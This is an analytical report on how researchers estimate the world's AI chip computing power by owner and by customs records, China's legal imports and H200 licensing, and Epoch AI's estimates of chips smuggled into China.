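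The estimated growth rate depends on the period measured. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) gives the 2.5-fold annual rate since 2024. Epoch AI had earlier reported 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022, a period that includes 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and the H100. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI says these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between Nvidia's chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of July 2026.

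Individual chipmakers' shipments grow unevenly. Broadcom's TPU shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were about the same as at the end of 2025. In the third quarter they rose by about 65% to some 800,000 chips, and their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100e because the newer chips were also more powerful, as Josh You reported in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

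Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the accumulated stock grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it kept growing at that rate from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, it passed 30 million around the middle of 2026 and will reach about 50 million by the end of the year.

### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI doesn't know the average lag between a chip's sale and its operation, but it calculates that if the lag is one quarter, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. The 4 million not yet running is more than ChinaTalk's total for China. The gap is this large because sales are growing so quickly that the latest quarter makes up a large part of all the computing power ever sold.

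Epoch doesn't subtract broken or retired chips from its total, but this has little effect because older chips are a small share of it. Epoch expects most chips to last three to six years. In the quarterly data, 2022 and 2023 together account for about 1.6 million H100e, so even if all those chips had stopped working, the total for 2025 would fall by only 8%. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for the other makers, but the missing sales also matter little because they were small by today's standards.

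The total could be higher because Epoch leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi and those of start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch thinks that all the makers it omits account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, which could still be as much as 2 million H100e. Many of the omitted chips are probably weak, however. Meta said in March 2026 that it had installed "hundreds of thousands" of its own, but most were likely older models with a small fraction of an H100's power.

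Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips and quarters have a 90% interval from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central figure. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia, which publishes the most information.

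## Assigning chips to countries by owner and by customs record

Epoch AI counts AI chips by country in two separate databases. AI Chip Owners, released in April 2026, assigns chips by owner and puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5%. AI Chip Imports, released in October 2026 and updated in November, uses customs records and puts China's share at about 10%.

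### Allocating chips to owners

Google and Amazon kept their own chips through 2025, so Epoch assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainiums to Amazon. Nvidia is harder because it has many customers and doesn't say how much each one buys. Epoch AI estimates the purchases of the five largest in four steps:

1. It starts with Nvidia's remarks to investors. For most of 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud providers made up about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.
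2. It splits the revenue among companies using analysts' estimates. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated in late 2024 that Microsoft had bought 485,000 Nvidia chips that year and Meta 224,000.
3. It compares the result with capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, Nvidia hardware would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's budget in 2025, just as Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch therefore raised the share to 13%.
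4. It converts revenue into chips. The largest buyers pay 5% to 10% less than others, so Epoch gives them 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue implies.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch's estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |

Nvidia sold about 2.37 million H100e outside China from July to September 2025. Microsoft's 21% comes to 498,000 H100e, and the discount raises that to between 510,000 and 530,000.

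Epoch uses electricity capacity to estimate how many chips CoreWeave has. CoreWeave is the largest of the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. It added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. In 2025 it reported only megawatts each quarter, so Epoch divided them by the power that each newer chip needs. Including chips waiting to be installed, CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100e at the end of the year. As a check, Epoch calculated that the running chips would have earned $4.93 billion at typical rental prices, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

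Epoch AI's database has no complete total for the United States because about a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia chips belongs to owners it doesn't list separately. Many are probably smaller cloud companies, some American and some not. Epoch estimates that the five large American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. CoreWeave and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, together held another 1.4 million H100e, or 7%, so American companies owned at least 78%.

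The true share may be higher than 71%. The day after publishing that figure, Epoch AI corrected an error: it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. According to its changelog, the mistake had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, roughly as much as all Chinese companies owned. If the 71% came from the uncorrected total, the five companies' share was almost 75%.

### Chinese owners

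For China, Epoch looks at which products Nvidia sold instead of who bought them. It assumes Chinese companies bought all the chips Nvidia designed for their market (the A800, H800 and H20), along with 10% to 20% of the A100s sold before the October 2022 controls. That gives a median of 400,000 H100e. Epoch also counts AMD's export chip, the MI308X. AMD reported $390 million of sales to China in 2025, which is about 32,500 chips at $12,000 each.

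Huawei supplies most of the rest. Epoch assigns every Ascend chip to a Chinese owner and assumes that Huawei sold all it made, so any unsold stock would make the Chinese total too high. The assumption about Nvidia's export chips matters much less, because the H20s that Nvidia sold to a customer outside China, worth about $500 million, amount to only about 6,000 H100e.

The world total still includes smuggled chips because Nvidia recorded their sale. They are counted under "Other", the group that includes the server makers and small cloud companies that first bought them. According to Epoch AI's FAQ, users have been able to display its smuggling estimate as a separate category since 30 April 2026.

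### Why Nvidia's revenue by country is a poor guide

Nvidia also reports revenue by country, but those figures are an unreliable guide to where its chips end up, because its direct customers are often server manufacturers, such as Foxconn in Taiwan, that build the chips into machines for someone else. Customers headquartered in Taiwan provided about 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. Nvidia estimated that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its data-centre revenue from those Taiwanese customers.

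Billing addresses also don't show where chips are, because a company can receive its invoices at a purchasing office in Singapore and have the servers delivered to Texas. The end customer's nationality doesn't show this either, since an American company can own a server in Malaysia. Nvidia's figure for end customers also combines the United States with Europe, so it can't give an American total.

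### Following chips through customs

Customs records follow the goods instead of the invoice. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, which gives researchers a common starting point, as the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explained. Chips that China makes for itself never cross a border, so Epoch adds an estimate of domestic production. The basic calculation for any country is:

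chips in the country = chips made there + chips imported − chips exported

AI chips are hard to find in customs records because the international product codes that customs agencies use are much broader than "AI chip". OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), a trade database, uses two codes as substitutes, 854231 for processors and controllers and 847180 for a group of computer equipment that includes servers. World imports under the processor code were $304 billion in 2023. Even in the year to January 2025, when Nvidia's sales were much larger than in 2023, its data-centre compute revenue was only a third of that. Most of the $304 billion must therefore be other processors or goods that crossed more than one border.

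Broader product codes are worse for counting AI chips because they include more unrelated goods. Code 84 covers everything from PCs and AI servers to nuclear reactors, as Tom's Hardware noted when it looked at Taiwan's exports to the United States. Epoch AI doesn't list, in its summary of the import database, the product codes or the prices it uses to convert dollar values into chip counts.

The price makes a large difference. The United States imported $143.2 billion of "computer processing units" in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), in a DIGITIMES article on a tariff exemption for data-centre equipment. Suppose that all of them were servers with Nvidia B200s. Epoch puts the cost of a B200 system, including networking, at just under $50,000 per chip. The conversion is then:

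1. $143.2 billion ÷ $50,000 = 2.9 million chips.
2. 2.9 million chips × 2.53 H100e per chip = 7.2 million H100e.

This result is plausible. The world added about 10 million H100e in those six months, and 何 reports that the United States acquired 78% of that, or about 7.8 million. The close match is partly luck, because the imports also included ordinary servers and other AI chips with different prices. Dividing by $37,000, the price of a B200 alone, would give 9.8 million H100e, nearly everything the world added. That price is too low because customs agencies value the whole machine.

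### Server assembly and re-exports

A chip can cross several borders before anyone uses it. Suppose 1,000 B200s, worth $37 million, go from Taiwan to a factory in Mexico. The factory builds them into servers worth $50 million and sends them to Texas. Adding Mexican and US imports together gives $87 million and counts each chip twice.

Subtracting Mexico's exports from its imports in dollars doesn't work either. Mexico would have minus $13 million of chips, because the servers it exports are worth more than the imported parts in them. The researcher first has to convert each shipment into a number of chips, using a chip price for imports and a server price for exports. Mexico then imports 1,000 chips and exports 1,000, so it keeps none.

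The same subtraction applies to trading hubs such as Hong Kong and Singapore, where goods may leave again without any assembly. Epoch describes its figures as shares of the compute that "ended up" in each country, so it presumably removes re-exports, but it doesn't explain how in its summary.

### Whether customs records include smuggled chips

Smuggled chips can appear in customs data, depending on whose records the researcher uses. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A count based on Malaysia's records would leave in Malaysia most of the servers that China's records place in China.

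If neither the exporting nor the importing country records a shipment, a customs count still assigns the chips to the last country that reported receiving them. This can make the Chinese total too low and a transit country's total too high. Epoch's summary of AI Chip Imports doesn't specify whether the 10% for China is adjusted for this.

### American-owned chips in other countries

American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, so the ownership and customs totals for the United States should differ even if both are accurate.

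Epoch's customs figure of 72% for the United States covers 2022 through the first half of 2026, but its ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, so comparing them requires adjusting the customs figure to that date. The world had about 30 million H100e by the middle of 2026, and 72% of that is 21.6 million. Subtracting the 7.8 million that the United States acquired in the first half of 2026 leaves 13.8 million at the end of 2025, or 69% of the 20 million H100e then in the world.

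American companies owned at least 78% on that date. The difference of nine percentage points is about 1.8 million H100e, more than all the chips Chinese companies had bought through official channels. It is a rough estimate of how many American-owned chips were abroad, minus any foreign-owned chips in the United States. The 69% figure is more useful for questions about electricity or which government has jurisdiction over a data centre, while the ownership figure is better for questions about which companies decide who gets to use the chips.

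### Reconciling 5% with 10%

The difference between ownership and location explains much less of the gap in China's case. Epoch AI thinks that most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China, and it knows of no American cloud company that has installed Nvidia's export chips there. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad don't explain the gap, because neither count includes them in China's total.

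Smuggling explains more of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025. Moving those chips from "Other" to China raises the Chinese share without changing the world total. By ChinaTalk's estimate, the smaller Chinese makers that the ownership count omits add about 200,000 H100e.

| What the count includes, end of 2025 | Chinese total | Share of world |
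|---|---|---|
| Official imports and Huawei chips | 1.05 million H100e | just over 5% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.7 million H100e | 8.6% |
| Plus other Chinese makers | 1.9 million H100e | 9.5% |

This may not be a full explanation, because the smuggling estimate is very uncertain. China's share would be under 8% at the low end of Epoch's range (290,000 H100e) and 14% at the high end (1.6 million).

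The dates are also a problem. Epoch's 10% includes the first half of 2026, so it implies that China had about 3 million H100e by the middle of the year. China would have had to add 1.1 million in six months to get there from 1.9 million. Epoch forecasts that Huawei will make 880,000 H100e in all of 2026, or 440,000 in half a year. The remaining 660,000 would have had to come from smaller Chinese makers, AMD's export chips and smuggling, since the first licensed H200s didn't arrive until August. That equals Epoch's median estimate for two years of smuggling.

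China may instead have had more than 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, either because smuggling was above the median or because Chinese makers produced more than these figures assume. Alternatively, the customs method may overestimate China's imports, for example by treating some ordinary servers as AI servers.

Epoch's documentation is clear about what the ownership count leaves out but less clear about the customs count. The customs count includes chips made in China by unnamed companies, so the 200,000 H100e from smaller companies may or may not belong in the comparison.

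China's share also depends on whether the estimate measures chips or computing power. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of its AI computing power, so the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

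## Legal exports to China and what licence records show

In April 2026, ChinaTalk counted about 2 million AI chips that Chinese companies had legally bought from Nvidia and AMD since 2020. Those chips total about 463,000 H100e, an average of less than a quarter of an H100 each, because three-quarters of them are H20s.

| Chip | Chips bought | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 13% |
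| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 8% |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 25% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 48% |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 600 | 0.1% |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 | 5% |
| Total | 1,966,000 | 463,000 | |

The H800 was legal to export for less than a year and makes up only 6% of the chips, but it provides a quarter of the computing power. Chinese companies bought 13 times as many H20s, which gave them less than twice as much computing power.

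ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the total is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, so the top is about 1.4 times the bottom. For smuggled chips, the top is seven times the bottom. For the total, ChinaTalk can work from public accounts and can treat nearly every A800, H800 and H20 as a sale to China, because Nvidia designed those chips for that market.

### The weakest items in the total

The A100 doesn't have that advantage, because Nvidia sold it all over the world. ChinaTalk's figure comes from Epoch's data. If it reflects the middle of Epoch's 10% to 20% range for China's share, Nvidia sold about 1.3 million A100s in total. A share of 10% would lower the Chinese total by about 21,000 H100e, and a share of 20% would raise it by the same amount.

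ChinaTalk attributes most of its interval to the A100, but 21,000 H100e is less than a third of the distance from 463,000 to either end. Some of the remaining uncertainty must come from elsewhere, such as the number of A100s sold worldwide. Epoch's Nvidia data start in 2022, so the count may leave out A100s that Chinese companies bought in 2020 and 2021.

An error in the H20's assumed price could affect the total more than the A100's share. If the true average price was 20% lower than Epoch assumes, the total would rise by 56,000 H100e.

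The figure for AMD's MI308X is probably too high. ChinaTalk counts each chip as 0.66 H100e, which implies a total processing performance (TPP) of about 10,500. But ChinaTalk also describes the chip as AMD's equivalent of the H20, which Nvidia built to stay within the US limits. A chip below the main TPP limit of 4,800 can be worth at most 0.3 H100e. If AMD designed the MI308X to stay below that limit, the total should be at least 12,000 H100e lower.

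### What a licence records

A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to BIS. The application describes the item, its quantity and its value, and names the exporter, the buyer, the end user and any intermediaries.

Licence files contain details that no public source has, but they cover very little of ChinaTalk's total of 463,000 H100e, because Nvidia sold almost all of those chips before the rules required a licence for them. An official with access to every licence would still need the companies' sales records to check the total.

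If a chip needs a licence, the approved quantity is an upper limit on legal sales. A licence normally lasts four years, and the exporter doesn't have to use it. The buyer may order fewer chips than the licence allows, or none, and the Chinese government may refuse to let the chips in.

Nvidia's H20 sales in 2025 show how far actual sales can fall short of estimates. In August, when the US government began issuing licences, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China in a quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved (Fortune, 2025). Large orders never came, and the company sold only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of its next earnings call. At roughly $12,500 per chip, that is about 4,000 H20s, compared with the 160,000 to 400,000 implied by the estimate.

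### What the public can see

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department keep licence applications confidential unless the secretary decides that releasing the information is in the national interest. Congressional committees can ask for the details but face restrictions on publishing them. The department's annual reports to Congress mostly give totals, such as the number of applications and approvals, which are too broad to show how many AI chips a Chinese company may buy.

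Outsiders depend on what officials and companies choose to disclose. In mid-July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said H200 deliveries to China had begun in very limited numbers, according to the Chinese business news organisation Caixin (*英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期*, 2026). The press didn't report the first arrivals until August, perhaps because the chips left Nvidia some time before Chinese buyers received them.

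In its filing for the quarter that ended on 26 July, Nvidia (2026) said its licences covered "small amounts" of H200s for specific Chinese customers. It had shipped only a fraction of what they allowed, and those shipments made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue. The filing does not give the number of chips licensed or shipped.

The same filing lists $7.9 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, which is at least nine times the licensed chip sales. The revenue figure covers all Nvidia's products, and Nvidia assigns each sale to the place where the direct customer has its headquarters, wherever the goods are shipped.

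Nvidia used to classify revenue by billing address instead of headquarters. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's revenue from China by billing address was $2.8 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2025. By headquarters, it was $4 billion for the same quarter. Neither figure could have included H20s shipped to China, because the US government had not yet issued any licences for them.

### How many H200s the US rule allows

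The 50% cap in the January 2026 rule is based on American sales of a chip model from its first sale to the date of the licence application, according to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. BIS can calculate the limit from the sales history in the application, but everyone else has to estimate it.

CNAS (2026), the think tank known for its smuggling estimates, did so in two steps:

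1. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, and CNAS assumed that 85% went to American customers, which is 1.7 million.
2. Half of 1.7 million is 850,000.

Including AMD's MI325X, which has its own limit under the same rule, brought the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. IAPS similarly reached about 890,000 chips in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. One H200 equals one H100e, so exports at the limit would have added almost twice as much computing power as ChinaTalk's legal total.

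CNAS and IAPS start from similar estimates of sales, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate. If Americans had bought 70% of the H200s instead of 85%, Nvidia's limit would have been 700,000. The limit also rises as American customers buy more. IAPS expected it to increase by 150,000 chips a quarter at first, while CNAS thought H200 purchases had largely levelled off. In March the Institute for Progress (2026) put the limit at up to one million.

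US officials also considered limiting each Chinese buyer to 75,000 H200 chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Ten buyers could then have bought up to 750,000 chips.

### Orders and approvals

Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each by December 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions*. Even if BIS had licensed exports up to the cap and Nvidia had delivered every chip, more than half of those orders would have gone unfilled.

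Reuters reported that by May 2026 the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The number of companies doesn't show how many chips the licences covered. Nvidia's phrase "small amounts" suggests that the total was much less than the cap, but Nvidia had orders for 2 million chips, so it might use that phrase for a fairly large number.

China's own restrictions reduced the quantity further. From July, officials allowed purchases for training, which might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story that cites earlier reporting by The Information.

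Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its fiscal year for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments, because demand had fallen. The charge is a reason not to treat the 2 million orders as a forecast of sales.

### How many H200s Nvidia sold to China

Sales increased after July. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported in its results announcement. Kress added that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume, but she didn't explain why.

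At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. Sales in the previous quarter were below $890 million, or fewer than 33,000 chips, so the total is between 89,000 and 122,000.

The price is the main weakness in this calculation, since it dates from December 2025. Licensed H200s have to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where they incur a 25% import tariff, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The tariff probably didn't raise the price, since Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of it on to customers. "Hopper products" could also include some H20s, which would mean more chips but less computing power for the same revenue.

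Every licensed H200 enters the United States for inspection at a laboratory before it goes to China, so American import records can include chips that don't stay in the country. Researchers who count the chips in the United States have to subtract them.

The figures for each stage differ enough that using the wrong one could change the estimate of China's legal imports several times over.

| Stage | H200s | Date of information |
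|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders | more than 2 million | December 2025 |
| US volume cap, including the MI325X | about 900,000 | January 2026 |
| US licences | number not public; ten approved buyers | May 2026 |
| Chinese approvals | possibly fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
| Nvidia's sales to China | about 89,000 to 122,000 | October 2026 |
| Receipts by Chinese internet companies | about 10,000 each for several companies | November 2026 |

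### The chips in Hong Kong

A claim reported by Reuters in November doesn't fit these figures. Two people said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow them into mainland China. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16 billion, about five times the most Nvidia could have earned from licensed sales to China by late October. Nvidia includes Hong Kong in its figures for China, so the chips being in Hong Kong doesn't explain the difference.

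Nvidia or a distributor may still own most of the chips, in which case Nvidia has not yet recorded a sale to a Chinese customer. Nvidia may instead have sold them to a company based elsewhere, which then sent them to Hong Kong. The number could also be wrong, since it comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with licences for "small amounts".

Prices in mainland China suggest that few of the chips have got through. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is about $110,000 per chip, or four times what Nvidia was charging, although the server price also covers other parts.

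If the report is right, a count of chips in China that includes Hong Kong would rise by as much as 600,000 H100e, more than all the legal sales in ChinaTalk's total. Chips in storage do no computing, so Nvidia's sales are a better guide to usable computing power. Adding those sales to ChinaTalk's total gives roughly 550,000 to 585,000 H100e by late October 2026, though some of these chips may still be in Hong Kong.

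### Legal sales that need no licence

Weaker chips that comply with the export rules can add to China's computing power without appearing in licence records. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion. That is almost 15 times the value of the licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October.

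If each card were as powerful as an H20, 3 million would equal about 450,000 H100e, nearly doubling ChinaTalk's legal total. The actual figure depends on the card's 8-bit rating and on how many Nvidia delivers. The cards don't belong in the total until Nvidia ships them, because it sold far fewer H20s and H200s than Chinese buyers ordered.

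## Estimating smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is larger than ChinaTalk's count of all the AI chips China bought legally (463,000 H100e). At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of the AI computing power inside China.

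The estimate covers finished chips and servers. Smuggled memory, and processor dies that Chinese chipmakers obtained illicitly, count towards China's own production instead.

Epoch estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. It counted chips as they left the legal supply chain (the diversion route) and as dealers sold them in China (the resale route). Since nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, the two totals should roughly match.

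### The alleged cases

The estimate based on diversion starts with a list of public allegations from indictments and journalists, covering 2024 and 2025. Epoch left out attempts it knew had failed.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
| Ten smaller cases | about 28,000 | about 28,000 | 10% |
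| Epoch's rounded total | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

Supermicro is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a contractor named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, and a third person with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of equipment to China. Prosecutors say that the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia and that brokers then moved most of them to China.

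The indictment gives a dollar value for the whole scheme, so the estimated number of chips depends on the models and their prices. Epoch assumed that half of the chips were B200s. If all of them had been H200s at $25,000 each, $2.5 billion would have bought 100,000 H100e. If all of them had been B200s at $37,000 each, it would have bought about 171,000 H100e.

How much of the equipment reached China is also uncertain. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth of servers did in April and May 2025. They also say that the Southeast Asian buyer couldn't have used or stored so many servers, so Epoch assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

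Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to smuggle goods (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). The guilty plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many chips reached China.

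### Megaspeed's missing chips

The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's inspectors had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch's figure of 50,000 is the difference. Epoch estimates that anywhere from zero to 50,000 chips went to China, because the uncatalogued chips may be in a warehouse. Senator Cotton's office described US officials finding controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre in the same case.

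Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it didn't say how many chips it had found. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told US officials that Megaspeed bought 50,000 fewer chips through hardware partners than it actually had. An inspection based on an incomplete list of purchases can find every chip on the list and still miss a diversion.

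Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing another 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company. These chips would equal about 44,000 H100e. But their import into Malaysia isn't evidence that they went on to China.

Documents from China provide more direct evidence that some Blackwell chips arrived there. Two Chinese firms listed Blackwell hardware in loan documents as equipment at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). One filing gave the serial number of a GB300 rack. Such a rack holds 72 chips, or about 180 H100e, so the documents show that Blackwell chips can reach Shanghai but are little evidence of how many have. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, later said that it had shipped to Malaysia a server that was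 found in Shanghai, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

Megaspeed denies any illicit transfers and points to inspections by US and Malaysian officials. Nvidia has called the diversion claims "debunked". The US Commerce Department nevertheless passed its investigation to the Justice Department, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that in November 2026 Malaysia was investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported AI hardware, and Singapore charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers.

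### From allegations to a total

Epoch adjusts the alleged total downwards for chips that never reached China and for false or exaggerated reports. It then adjusts upwards for smuggling that nobody detected:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of reports ÷ detection rate

The full model draws each input at random from a range, but using the middle of each range gives a similar answer:

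1. Supermicro: 75% of 141,000 is about 106,000 H100e.
2. Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 is about 56,000.
3. The smaller cases add about 28,000, for a total of 190,000.
4. Epoch's median for the accuracy of reports is 80%, which leaves 152,000.
5. Dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000.

Epoch's own median for this route is 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from the detection rate:

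| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.52 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 250,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

By comparison, the Megaspeed dispute has a modest effect. At a detection rate of 25%, the total would be about 430,000 H100e if none of the missing chips went to China and 780,000 if all of them did.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch based its median estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which it puts at 25% and 33%. It assumed a higher rate than for some other illicit trades, such as drug smuggling, because catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. These comparisons make 25% a reasonable guess, but they don't rule out 10% or 60%.

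If more than about 54% of smuggling has come to light, the true total is lower than the 282,000 H100e alleged. Epoch thinks it "almost certain" that the true figure is above 300,000. The diversion estimate alone doesn't support that much confidence, because its interval extends down to 180,000.

Using a single detection rate for every case may also make the total too high. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nine-tenths of the alleged computing power, and schemes that large are probably easier to detect than a broker selling a few dozen chips. If investigators had found 60% of the computing power moved in very large schemes and 10% of the rest, the same evidence would imply about 440,000 H100e instead of 610,000.

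A newly discovered case may not change the total, because the estimate already allows for undetected schemes. If journalists uncover a 2025 scheme involving 10,000 H100e, putting it through the formula with the detection rate unchanged adds 32,000 to the estimate. But the scheme may be one of those the estimate already allowed for, so its discovery is a reason to raise the detection rate as well as to add a case to the list.

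### Two versions of the detection range

Epoch's report gives the 90% range for the detection rate as 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The median is 25% in the text and 24.5% in the footnote.

The inputs and the results point to different answers. The median of a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that could be several times too high or too low, is the square root of the product of the range's two ends. The footnote's range of 10% to 60% gives 24.5%, so the stated median appears to come from that range. A range of 10% to 80% would give 28%.

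The published results fit an upper limit of 80% better than one of 60%. Dividing 152,000 by 28% gives about 540,000 H100e, close to Epoch's 530,000, while dividing by 24.5% gives 620,000. The published interval is also slightly wider than a 10% to 60% range would probably produce. The model therefore seems to use 80%, although different assumptions about how many Megaspeed chips reached China could produce the same results with 60%.

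The discrepancy changes the low end of the estimate but not the high end. Raising the top of the detection-rate range from 60% to 80% lowers the low estimate from 250,000 to 190,000 H100e, while a detection rate of 10% gives 1.52 million in both versions.

### Counting the sellers

The resale route doesn't need a detection rate for smuggling schemes. Its basic formula is:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that go through sellers

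The estimated number of sellers comes from journalists' investigations. In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. Epoch used a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reports gave a number.

Sales per seller are much less certain. Some sellers described selling dozens of chips a month, while one described a single order for 2,000. Epoch estimates 204 to 12,000 chips a year per seller. Epoch allows for larger volumes from April to July 2025, when the US government had restricted the H20, because the Financial Times reported that one dealer sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

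The geometric midpoints of Epoch's ranges for 2024 are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which gives about 118,000 chips. Epoch thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers, which raises the total to roughly 144,000. This is probably too low, because a few very large sellers can pull the average well above the typical seller's 1,560 chips.

The resale route gives a median of 700,000 H100e over the two years, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The high end is far above the median because the model multiplies the number of sellers by the sales per seller, and in some draws both are large.

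### Why averaging changes the interval and the median

To combine the two routes, Epoch draws a random total from each and takes a weighted average, repeating the process many times. It gives diversion more weight because several diversion cases come with specific quantities.

| | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
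| Combined | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is surprisingly high. The midpoint between 530,000 and 700,000 is 615,000, and the extra weight on diversion might be expected to bring the median below that.

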